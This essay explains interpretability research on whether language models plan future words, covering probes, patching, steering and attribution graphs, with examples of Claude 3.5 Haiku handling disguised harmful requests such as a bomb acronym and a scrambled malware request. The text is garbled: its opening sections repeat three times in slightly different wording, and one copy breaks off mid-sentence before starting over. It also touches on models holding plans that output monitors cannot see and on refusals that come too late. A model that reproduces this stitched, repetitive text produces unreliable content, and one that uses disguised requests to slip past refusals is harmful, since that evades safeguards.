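# Do language models know what they will say before they say it? Evidence from attribution graphs on planning and on recognising harmful requests

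## What it would mean for a language model to know its next words

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next in a passage. A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT writes its answers by repeating that calculation, one piece at a time. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of existing text, but in March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published evidence that a model sometimes chooses a word well before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and found that it sometimes picked a rhyme word before writing the line that ends in it. In another case, the same model spelled out a dangerous word piece by piece without having represented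 its meaning beforehand, and began to refuse only after it had written part of the answer.

Both findings matter for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that someone who monitors a model by reading its output cannot see a plan held only in the model's internal activity. A model that works out what it is writing only as it writes may refuse a harmful request too late.

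### How a model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe each layer as reading the vector, computing something from it and adding the result back in. They call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

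Every token position has its own residual stream. Part of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within a single position. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and what one head adds at position i is

output(i) = Σ A(i, j) · M · x(j), summed over all j ≤ i.

Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, and M is a matrix, fixed by training, that determines what information the head copies and how it writes that information. A(i, j) is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, and it depends on the text. The condition j ≤ i means that a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

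Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Texas", with one token per word. The model runs the text through all its layers, which is called a forward pass. After the last layer, it converts the residual stream at "Texas" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A selection step uses the probabilities to pick a token, say "is", and appends it to the text. The model then runs another forward pass to get the token after "is".

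### Why one token at a time does not settle the matter

Each forward pass yields one token, and the selection step discards the probabilities of the others. A plan could still carry over to the next pass, which can use earlier computations as well as the text. When the model processes "is" after "Texas", its attention heads can read the residual stream at "Texas", including anything the layers computed there that had no bearing on the choice of "is". In practice, the software stores what those heads need instead of computing it again.

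*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) explains why training would put useful information about later tokens at earlier positions. Training minimises the sum of the prediction errors at all positions, and the error at a late position depends partly on what the model computed at earlier ones. So when the model gets a late token wrong, training also corrects the computation at the earlier positions.

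To see whether a transformer would use this, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task. At each position the model receives a random number x and the result of a weighted coin toss. It has to return x on tails and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers on heads. Calculating that sum all at once is hard for a two-layer model, but it is easy if the model has already calculated and stored one sine at each earlier position. The models learned to store the sines in advance. Even when heads came up only 1% of the time, so that a stored sine had less than a one-in-ten chance of being needed, ordinary training brought the error down to 0.096. When they blocked the corrections from later positions during training, the error stayed at 1.10, not far below the 1.26 that a model gets by always answering zero.

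So transformers can prepare for later outputs, but they may not do so in ordinary writing, because a later pass can also work out what it needs from the text. Wu and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for why information useful for later tokens appears early. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it. In breadcrumbs, the computation for the present token also happens to be useful for later ones.

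Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), however, argued that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that this argument also applies to planning inside the model, but reply that people plan ahead when they speak even though their planning abilities are limited too. On this view, constant time per token limits how elaborate a plan can be, but choosing a rhyme a few words early requires little planning.

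### Three senses of "know"

Saying that a language model "knows" its next words can mean at least three things: that an observer can read information about those words from the model's activity, that the model uses this information, or that the model can report it. Testing each of these requires a different experiment.

To test whether information is readable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts that information from the model's internal activity. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models for a story featuring an animal. They recorded the models' activity at the end of the prompt, before the reply began, and trained probes to predict which of four animals would appear. The probes scored well above chance. Other probes predicted the length of a reply, or the option a model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Dong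 and colleagues call this response planning.

That seems too quick. As Hanna and Ameisen observe, a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and such a model has nothing to plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, raise another possibility for rhymes: if attention heads at a line break happen to copy information from the rhyme word before it, a probe at the line break will find the rhyme there even if nothing later reads it. There is some direct evidence for an innocent explanation in general text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a test on Google's Gemma 2,

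## What it would mean for a language model to know its next words

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT writes its answers by repeating that calculation, one piece at a time. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of existing text, which might suggest that they improvise, choosing each word only when its turn comes.

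In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. They found that the model sometimes picked a rhyme word before writing the line that ends in it. In another case, it spelled out a dangerous word piece by piece without first representing its meaning, and began to refuse only after it had written part of the answer.

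Both findings matter for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that a model could pursue a plan internally without alerting anyone who monitors it from outside. A model that works out what it is writing only as it writes may refuse a harmful request too late.

### How a model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading the vector, computing something from it, and adding the result back in. The paper uses the term "residual stream" for the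 running total, which is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

Every token position has its own residual stream. Part of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within a single position. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and what one head adds at position i is

output(i) = Σ A(i, j) · M · x(j), summed over all j ≤ i.

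Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j that the head takes as input. M is a learned matrix that determines what information the head copies and how it writes that information to its output. A(i, j) is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, and it depends on the text. The condition j ≤ i means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Texas", with one token per word. The model runs the text through all its layers, then converts the residual stream at "Texas" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. This run is called a forward pass. A selection step then picks a token, say "is", and appends it to the text, and the model runs again to get the token after "is".

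### Why one token at a time does not settle the matter

Each forward pass yields one token, and the selection step discards the other tokens' probabilities. A plan could still carry over to the next pass, because that pass can use the model's earlier internal computations as well as the text. When the model processes "is", its attention heads can read the residual stream at "Texas", including results computed there that did not affect the choice of "is".

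Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain why training would put something useful there. Training minimises the sum of the prediction errors at all positions, and the error at a late position depends partly on what the model computed at earlier ones. So when the model gets a late token wrong, training also adjusts the earlier computation.

To see whether a transformer would exploit this, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task. At each position the model receives a random number x and the result of a weighted coin toss. It has to return x on tails, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers on heads. That sum is hard for a two-layer model to compute all at once, but easy if it has already calculated and stored one sine at each earlier position. The models learned to store the sines. Even when heads came up only 1% of the time,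 so that a stored sine had less than a one-in-ten chance of being needed, ordinary training brought the scaled error down to 0.096. When Wu and colleagues blocked the corrections from later positions, the error stayed at 1.10, not far below the 1.26 that a model gets by always answering zero.

So transformers can prepare for later outputs. This doesn't show that they do so in ordinary writing, because a later pass can also work things out afresh from the text. Even when useful information appears early, it may be there by chance. Wu and colleagues distinguish pre-caching, in which the model computes something because later positions will need it, from breadcrumbs, in which the computation for the present token happens to help with later ones too.

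Kambhampati and colleagues, by contrast, argued in 2024 that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues accept that this applies to planning inside the model, but reply that people also have limited planning abilities and still plan ahead when they speak. Constant time per token limits how elaborate a plan could be, but choosing a rhyme a few words early requires only a simple one.

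### Three senses of "know"

"Know" can mean that an observer can read information about the model's next words from its activity, that the model uses this information, or that the model can report it. Testing each meaning requires a different kind of experiment.

To find out whether information is readable, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from a model's internal activity. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models for a story featuring an animal, recorded the models' activity before the reply began, and trained probes to predict which of four animals would appear. The probes' accuracy was well above chance. Other probes predicted the length of a reply, or the option a model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Dong and colleagues call this response planning.

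Predicting a model's future tokens from its internal state does not seem enough to show that the model plans them. Hanna and Ameisen observe that a probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a task that requires no planning. In rhyming text, attention heads at a line break may copy information from the rhyme word just before it, as Ma and Rui (2026) suggest in *Where's the Plan?* A probe would then find the rhyme at the line break even if no later computation uses it. There is also some evidence that general text involves breadcrumbs, meaning features that serve the next token and also happen to help predict later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that, in a test on Google's Gemma 2, the features that looked most like preparation for later positions contributed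 less to predicting future tokens than features that served the next token directly.

To show that a model uses the information, researchers must change the activity and see whether the output changes. One way to do this is steering, which adds or suppresses a direction in the residual stream. Maar and colleagues get a direction for rhymes by averaging a model's activity over many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracting the average over lines that rhyme with "sick". They then multiply this direction by 1.5 and add it at a single token position. If the model then tends to end its next line on a "pain" rhyme, activity at that position can control the rhyme, so the position is a planning site.

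The other common intervention is activation patching, which replaces activity from one run with activity from another. Hanna and Ameisen used it to check the animal result. They first repeated the probing with their own prompts. On Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probe again did well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at nearly every layer. They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the activity at the last token of one prompt, at all layers, into the run on the other. If that activity had fixed the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they patched, and usually the animal did not change at all. I think this is good evidence that the last token of the prompt does not settle the choice.

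## What it would mean for a language model to know its next words

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT writes its answers one piece at a time, repeating that calculation for each piece. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of existing text, which might suggest that a model settles on each word only when it writes it.

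In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. They found that the model sometimes picked a rhyme word before writing the line that ends in it. In another case, it spelled out a dangerous word piece by piece without first representing its meaning, and began to refuse only after it had written part of the answer.

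Both findings matter for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model could pursue a plan in its internal activity without alerting anyone who monitors it from outside. A model that works out what it is writing only as it writes may also refuse a harmful request too late.

### How a model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading the vector, computing something from it, and adding the result back in. The paper calls the running total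 the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

Every token position has its own residual stream. Part of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within a single position. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and what one head adds at position i is

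output(i) = Σ A(i, j) · M · x(j), summed over all j ≤ i.

Here x(j) is the head's input from the residual stream at position j. M is a matrix, learned in training, that determines what information the head copies and how it writes that information to the residual stream. A(i, j) is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, which depends on the text. The condition j ≤ i means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

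Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Texas", with one token per word. The model runs the text through all its layers, which is called a forward pass. After the last layer, it converts the residual stream at "Texas" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A selection step then picks a token, say "is", and appends it to the text. The model runs again to get the token after "is".

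### Why one token at a time does not settle the matter

Each forward pass yields one token, and the selection step discards the rest of the probabilities. A plan could still carry over to the next pass, because that pass can use more than the text. When the model processes "is", its attention heads can read the residual stream at "Texas", including information the layers computed there that did not affect the choice of "is".

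Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* why training could lead a model to compute information useful for later tokens. Training minimises the sum of the prediction errors at all positions, and the error at a late position depends partly on what the model computed at earlier ones. So when the model gets a late token wrong, training also adjusts the earlier computation.

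To see whether a transformer would exploit this, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task. At each position the model receives a random number x and the result of a weighted coin toss. It has to return x on tails, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers on heads. That sum is hard for a two-layer model to calculate all at once, but easy if it has already calculated and stored one sine at each earlier position. The models learned to calculate the sines in advance, even when heads came up only 1% of the time and a given sine had less than a one-in-ten chance of ever being needed. In that case, ordinary training brought the scaled error down to 0.096. When the researchers blocked the corrections from later positions, the error stayed at 1.10, not far below the 1.26 that a model gets by always answering zero.

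So transformers can prepare for later outputs, but they may not do so in ordinary writing, because a later pass can also work things out afresh from the text. Information that is useful later may also appear early by coincidence. Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching when the model computes something because it will be useful at later positions, and breadcrumbs when the computation for the current token happens to be useful for later ones too.

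Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argued that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) grant that this applies to planning inside the model, but reply that people's planning abilities are also limited, and people still plan ahead when they speak. The constant time per token limits how elaborate a plan could be, but choosing a rhyme a few words early takes little computation.

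### Three senses of "know"

Saying that a model "knows" its next words can mean that an observer can read information about them from the model's activity, that the model uses this information, or that the model can report it. Each meaning requires a different kind of experiment.

Researchers test whether information is readable from a model's internal activity by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict something from that activity. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models for a story featuring an animal, recorded their activity before they began to reply, and trained probes to predict which of four animals would appear. The probes did well above chance. Other probes predicted the length of a reply, or the option a model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Dong and colleagues call this response planning.

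A probe's success at predicting future tokens may not show that the model plans them. Hanna and Ameisen observe that a probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a task that requires no planning. For rhymes, Ma and Rui (2026) suggest in *Where's the Plan?* that attention heads at a line break may copy information from the rhyme word just before it. A probe would then find the rhyme at the line break even if no later computation uses it. There is also some evidence for breadcrumbs in general text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a test on Google's Gemma 2 in which the internal features that looked most like preparation for later positions contributed less to predicting future tokens than features that served the next token directly.

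To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the activity and checking whether the output changes. One way is steering, which adds or suppresses a direction in the residual stream. To get a direction for rhymes, Maar and colleagues average a model's activity over many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick". They then add 1.5 times the difference at a single token position. If the model then tends to end its next line on a "pain" rhyme, activity at that position can control the rhyme, which makes the position a planning site.

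The other common intervention is activation patching, which replaces activity from one run with activity from another. Hanna and Ameisen used it to check the animal result. They first repeated the probing with their own prompts. On Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probe again did well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at every layer but the first. They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the activity at the last token of one prompt, at all layers, into the run on the other. If that activity had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they patched, and usually the animal did not change at all. This is good evidence that the last token of the prompt does not determine the choice, but weaker evidence that nothing in the prompt does,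 since later passes could still read the positions that the patch did not change.

Interventions can also mislead in the other direction. A strong enough intervention will change almost any output, sometimes by breaking the model, so in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) draw no conclusion when steering produces nonsense.

The obvious way to test reportability is to ask the model. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and told them to name, without reasoning first, the k-th word they would write if they answered it normally. (The main text gives k as 1 to 10, the appendix as 1 to 3.) Between 38% and 60% of the predictions matched, depending on the model. Many answers open with predictable words, so a self-report test needs a comparison with what an outsider would guess. Naphade and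 colleagues compared models with one another and found that, on average across their tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own rates of behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. As a control, they asked the models the same question about capable AI agents in general. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their measured behaviour at only 0.24. The generic predictions did just as well, at 0.28. The study measured rates of behaviour rather than next words, so it does not contradict Naphade and colleagues, but it shows how a correct self-description can come from general knowledge about AI.

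In practice, a model can know something in one of the three senses but not in another. Dong and colleagues found that probes predicted the length of a model's reply much better than the model did when asked. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in large Qwen and Llama models, yet patching the activity there had almost no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where a model did not accurately report the computation it used. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

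### Planning an answer and recognising a request

A model can recognise what a user wants without having planned the words of its reply. If someone asks for a poem about a harbour in winter, the model can represent the topic and the request for a poem without having settled on any word of the poem. Even then, a probe on the prompt might predict "snow" or "ice" fairly well from the topic alone.

The distinction matters most for refusals. A probe that predicts a refusal from the prompt may be detecting the harmfulness of the request rather than a plan for the reply. The two can be separate inside a model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steering along one direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along another tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement of the instruction.

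In the case of the dangerous word, the model initially lacked both kinds of knowledge. The user had hidden "bomb" in the initials of other words, and the model put the word together without first representing what it meant. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "doesn't know what it plans to say until it actually says it". It could not recognise the request either, since the request was about that word. Recognising the request depended on writing the word because the word was disguised. When a user asks openly how to make a bomb, a model can recognise the request without having planned any of its answer.

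### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation of a word or concept that causes the model to write it later than the next token. Backward planning requires that the same representation also shape the words leading up to the planned word, so that it fits.

In their example, the sentence about Texas, a model may well have a representation of "Austin" at the position of "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the "Austin" representation also helped cause "is", which is unlikely because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. The rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku is different because suppressing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it.

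Maar and colleagues define forward planning as the creation of representations that encode properties of a later word, and they require causation only for successful planning. Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition seems better, because under the looser one, decoding those properties with a probe could be enough to show forward planning.

Nainani and colleagues require a representation that points to a future word. Suppressing it must change the next token, change at least one token between that token and the future word, and remove the future word from the output. This is a looser test of backward planning than Hanna and Ameisen's, because the words in between only have to change and need not suit the planned word. But Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the future word already appears in the prompt, since the model may only be attending to it there.

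Each of these tests needs a candidate representation to work on, and there are many candidates. Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model that Nainani and colleagues studied, has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each (a feature is a pattern of activity that tends to stand for one recognisable concept). A prompt of 100 tokens therefore gives some 40 million combinations of feature and position. Attribution graphs are diagrams of which features contributed to a given output token, so they can narrow down the candidates.

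## How an attribution graph is made and what it leaves out

To make an attribution graph, researchers choose a prompt and one token of the model's response, then work backwards to the features that made that token more or less likely. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers first train a second, more readable model to imitate part of the original. The graph describes this second model, and only experiments on the original can show whether the two work the same way.

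### Replacing neurons with features

The neurons in a model's MLPs are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders to address this. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input, but it has many more units, called features, and only a few of them are active at a time.

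The simplest kind of transcoder imitates a single layer. If h is the MLP's input, Hanna and Ameisen give the calculation as

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec.

Here z is the list of feature activations, most of them zero, and f is the function that produces them. Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is what one feature adds to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues instead used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and every later one. At layer ℓ,

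a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all ℓ′ ≤ ℓ.

The residual stream is x(ℓ), the feature activations are a(ℓ), and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of the MLP's true output, y(ℓ). JumpReLU keeps a value that is above a threshold and turns any other value into zero. Training minimises the squared error Σ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² plus a penalty for active features,

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i), summed over all features i.

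Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features, and λ determines how much each one costs.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because each feature can write to many layers. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and single-layer transcoders need a new feature each time. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these with features in the first layer.

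The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the MLPs completely with the imitation in a small 18-layer research model. The imitation's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, excluding easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, and tokens it got wrong. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular response, so they fit the imitation to each prompt separately.

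### Fitting the imitation to one prompt

To do the fitting, the researchers calculate the difference between the MLP's true output and the imitation at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs and no readable meaning. The researchers also copy the attention patterns, the shares A(i, j), and the numbers by which the model rescales its residual stream from the original run, and hold them fixed.

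The result, called a local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt. The error constants correct for whatever a transcoder gets wrong, however bad it is, so this match is no evidence that the features are right.

With attention fixed, a head only copies and multiplies, so one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t).

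Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature s. The effective weight w(s → t) is how much one unit of activation in s adds to the input of the target t, through the residual stream and the attention heads but not through any other feature. The values of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

In this invented example, the residual stream holds only two numbers at each position. At the token "Dallas", a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds (1, 0) to the stream. At the last token, the input to a "say Austin" feature is twice the first number plus the second. One attention head connects the two positions. It puts half of its attention on "Dallas" and copies what it reads there without otherwise changing it. Each unit of "Texas" arrives as (0.5, 0) and adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the input of "say Austin". A "say a capital" feature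 at the last token adds (0, 1) to the stream for each unit of activation, so each unit also adds 1 to the input of "say Austin", without needing an attention head.

| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Edge to "say Austin" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Texas", at "Dallas" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| "say a capital", at the last token | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Error node | n/a | n/a | −1 |
| Total input | | | 6 |

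If the threshold is 2.5, "say Austin" is active at 6. Without "Texas" its input would be 2, so it would be inactive. This prediction assumes the head would still give half of its attention to "Dallas".

### Pruning and grouping

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges into each node and scale them so that they add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. So if "say Austin" provides 0.6 of the input to the output token "Austin", the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If P is the matrix of all these shares, adding up paths of every length gives

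P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most and looking at the tokens it promotes. They combine features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In a prompt that asks for an acronym, three features respond to different forms of the word "digital", but they can be grouped because only the first letter matters for the acronym. Grouping is also necessary because features are often narrower than the concepts researchers care about. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature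 was active on all twelve.

This step depends on judgement, and none of the automatic methods they tried could replace it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic pipeline and compares its labelled groups with random sets of features of the same size from the same layers.

Feature labels can also be wrong. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a feature that seemed, from its published example texts, to be about making bombs. But it responded just as strongly to a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" and to a username containing "bombayrocks".

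### Reading and testing a graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues made, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. "Capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin". Direct edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph suggests that the model both works out the state and uses a memorised link between the two cities.

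After labelling and grouping the features, the researchers tested this by suppressing one group at a time in Claude itself. They set the group's features to a negative multiple of their original activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

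The researchers then made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features that represent California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression alone, because damaging a model can easily stop it from saying "Austin" but is unlikely to make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers activated.

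Some of the other results were bound to agree with the graph. In these experiments, the researchers choose an intervention layer, fix the MLP outputs up to that layer at values that include the change, and let the rest of the model run normally. Up to the chosen layer, the changed feature affects others exactly as the direct edges predict, because the procedure blocks indirect effects. If a graph shows A promoting B, B promoting C, and C promoting a token, then suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. The real test is the effect on C and the token, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

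The size of an effect is harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several intervention layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. An experiment like the California swap therefore shows that the features can control the answer, but reveals little about how much they normally contribute.

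The Dallas example involves an intermediate step but no planning, since "Austin" is the next token. The model represents "Texas" in an earlier layer than "Austin", but a plan has to appear earlier in the text. A graph shows both layer and position, so researchers can start from a word the model wrote and check whether any path to it passes through a feature for that word several tokens earlier.

### What fixed attention hides

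Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why the later position attended to the earlier one. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the first "Sally", but that explains very little. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year World War II ended, with three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question. It left out how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that computation worked through attention.

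A gap like this could make the model seem to choose earlier than it did. In the multiple-choice question, all the letters were available from the start, and the model chose one by attending to it. Someone who saw only the edge from the early B might think the model had chosen B at that point. Similarly, a model could store several candidates for a later word and choose between them just before writing it. The graph would show where the chosen word was stored but not the late choice.

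An attribution graph can also miss a real effect. If a feature affects later text only by changing where attention goes, the graph has no edge for that effect. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* would miss it too, because they also kept attention fixed.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of the gap four months later. Before a head divides up its attention, it computes a score for each pair of positions:

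score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · W_QK · x(j).

Here W_QK is another matrix fixed by training. If x(i) and x(j) are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and errors, so researchers can see which pairs raised it. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the scores depended on whether a token was a name and whether it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from the attention calculation of a small share of the heads, the model guessed other aunts' names instead. For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to options with an active "correct answer" feature.

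Even so, they could not find out in detail how the model computed the "correct answer" feature, because error nodes obscured its inputs. The method also explains attention scores rather than the final shares of attention, which depend on competition between positions, and it uses a different kind of feature, whose effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. The graphs in the original study of Claude 3.5 Haiku came before this work and do not explain attention patterns at all.

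### Inactive features and unreadable errors

By default, graphs contain only active features, although a model's response can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain an answer about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but a graph for that prompt doesn't show those features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

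The same problem affects the study of late refusals. If a model starts to comply with a harmful request, the features that would have produced a refusal may be inactive and therefore missing from the graph for its first word. Researchers can add specific inactive features to a graph, or compare it with a graph for a similar request that the model refused, but they need some idea of what to look for.

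Error nodes cause a different problem, because a path cannot be traced back past one. They can carry much of the influence from the input to the output. For a short sentence about contacting a patent examiner, 61% of that influence passed through features rather than error nodes when the graph used a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% when it used single-layer transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write password-stealing software, scrambling the letters of the request, and Claude refused. The graph shows that features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, before the reply began. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph doesn't show which part of the request caused the refusal.

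If a trail ends in an error node, the model may have represented the concept earlier than the first readable feature on that trail, in a form that the transcoder missed. For the same reason, not finding a feature for a future word is only weak evidence that the model had no plan.

An incomplete graph can still lead to a correct prediction. Chen and Lindsey made a graph for a prompt that spelled out "B O M B", told the model to put the letters together, and asked how to make one. Claude refused, but in the graph "make" contributed little to the refusal. This suggested that Claude would still refuse if "make" were changed to "detect", and it did, even though the new request was harmless. They could not find the underlying cause, because the harmful-request features led back largely to error nodes.

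### Steps that may exist only in the imitation

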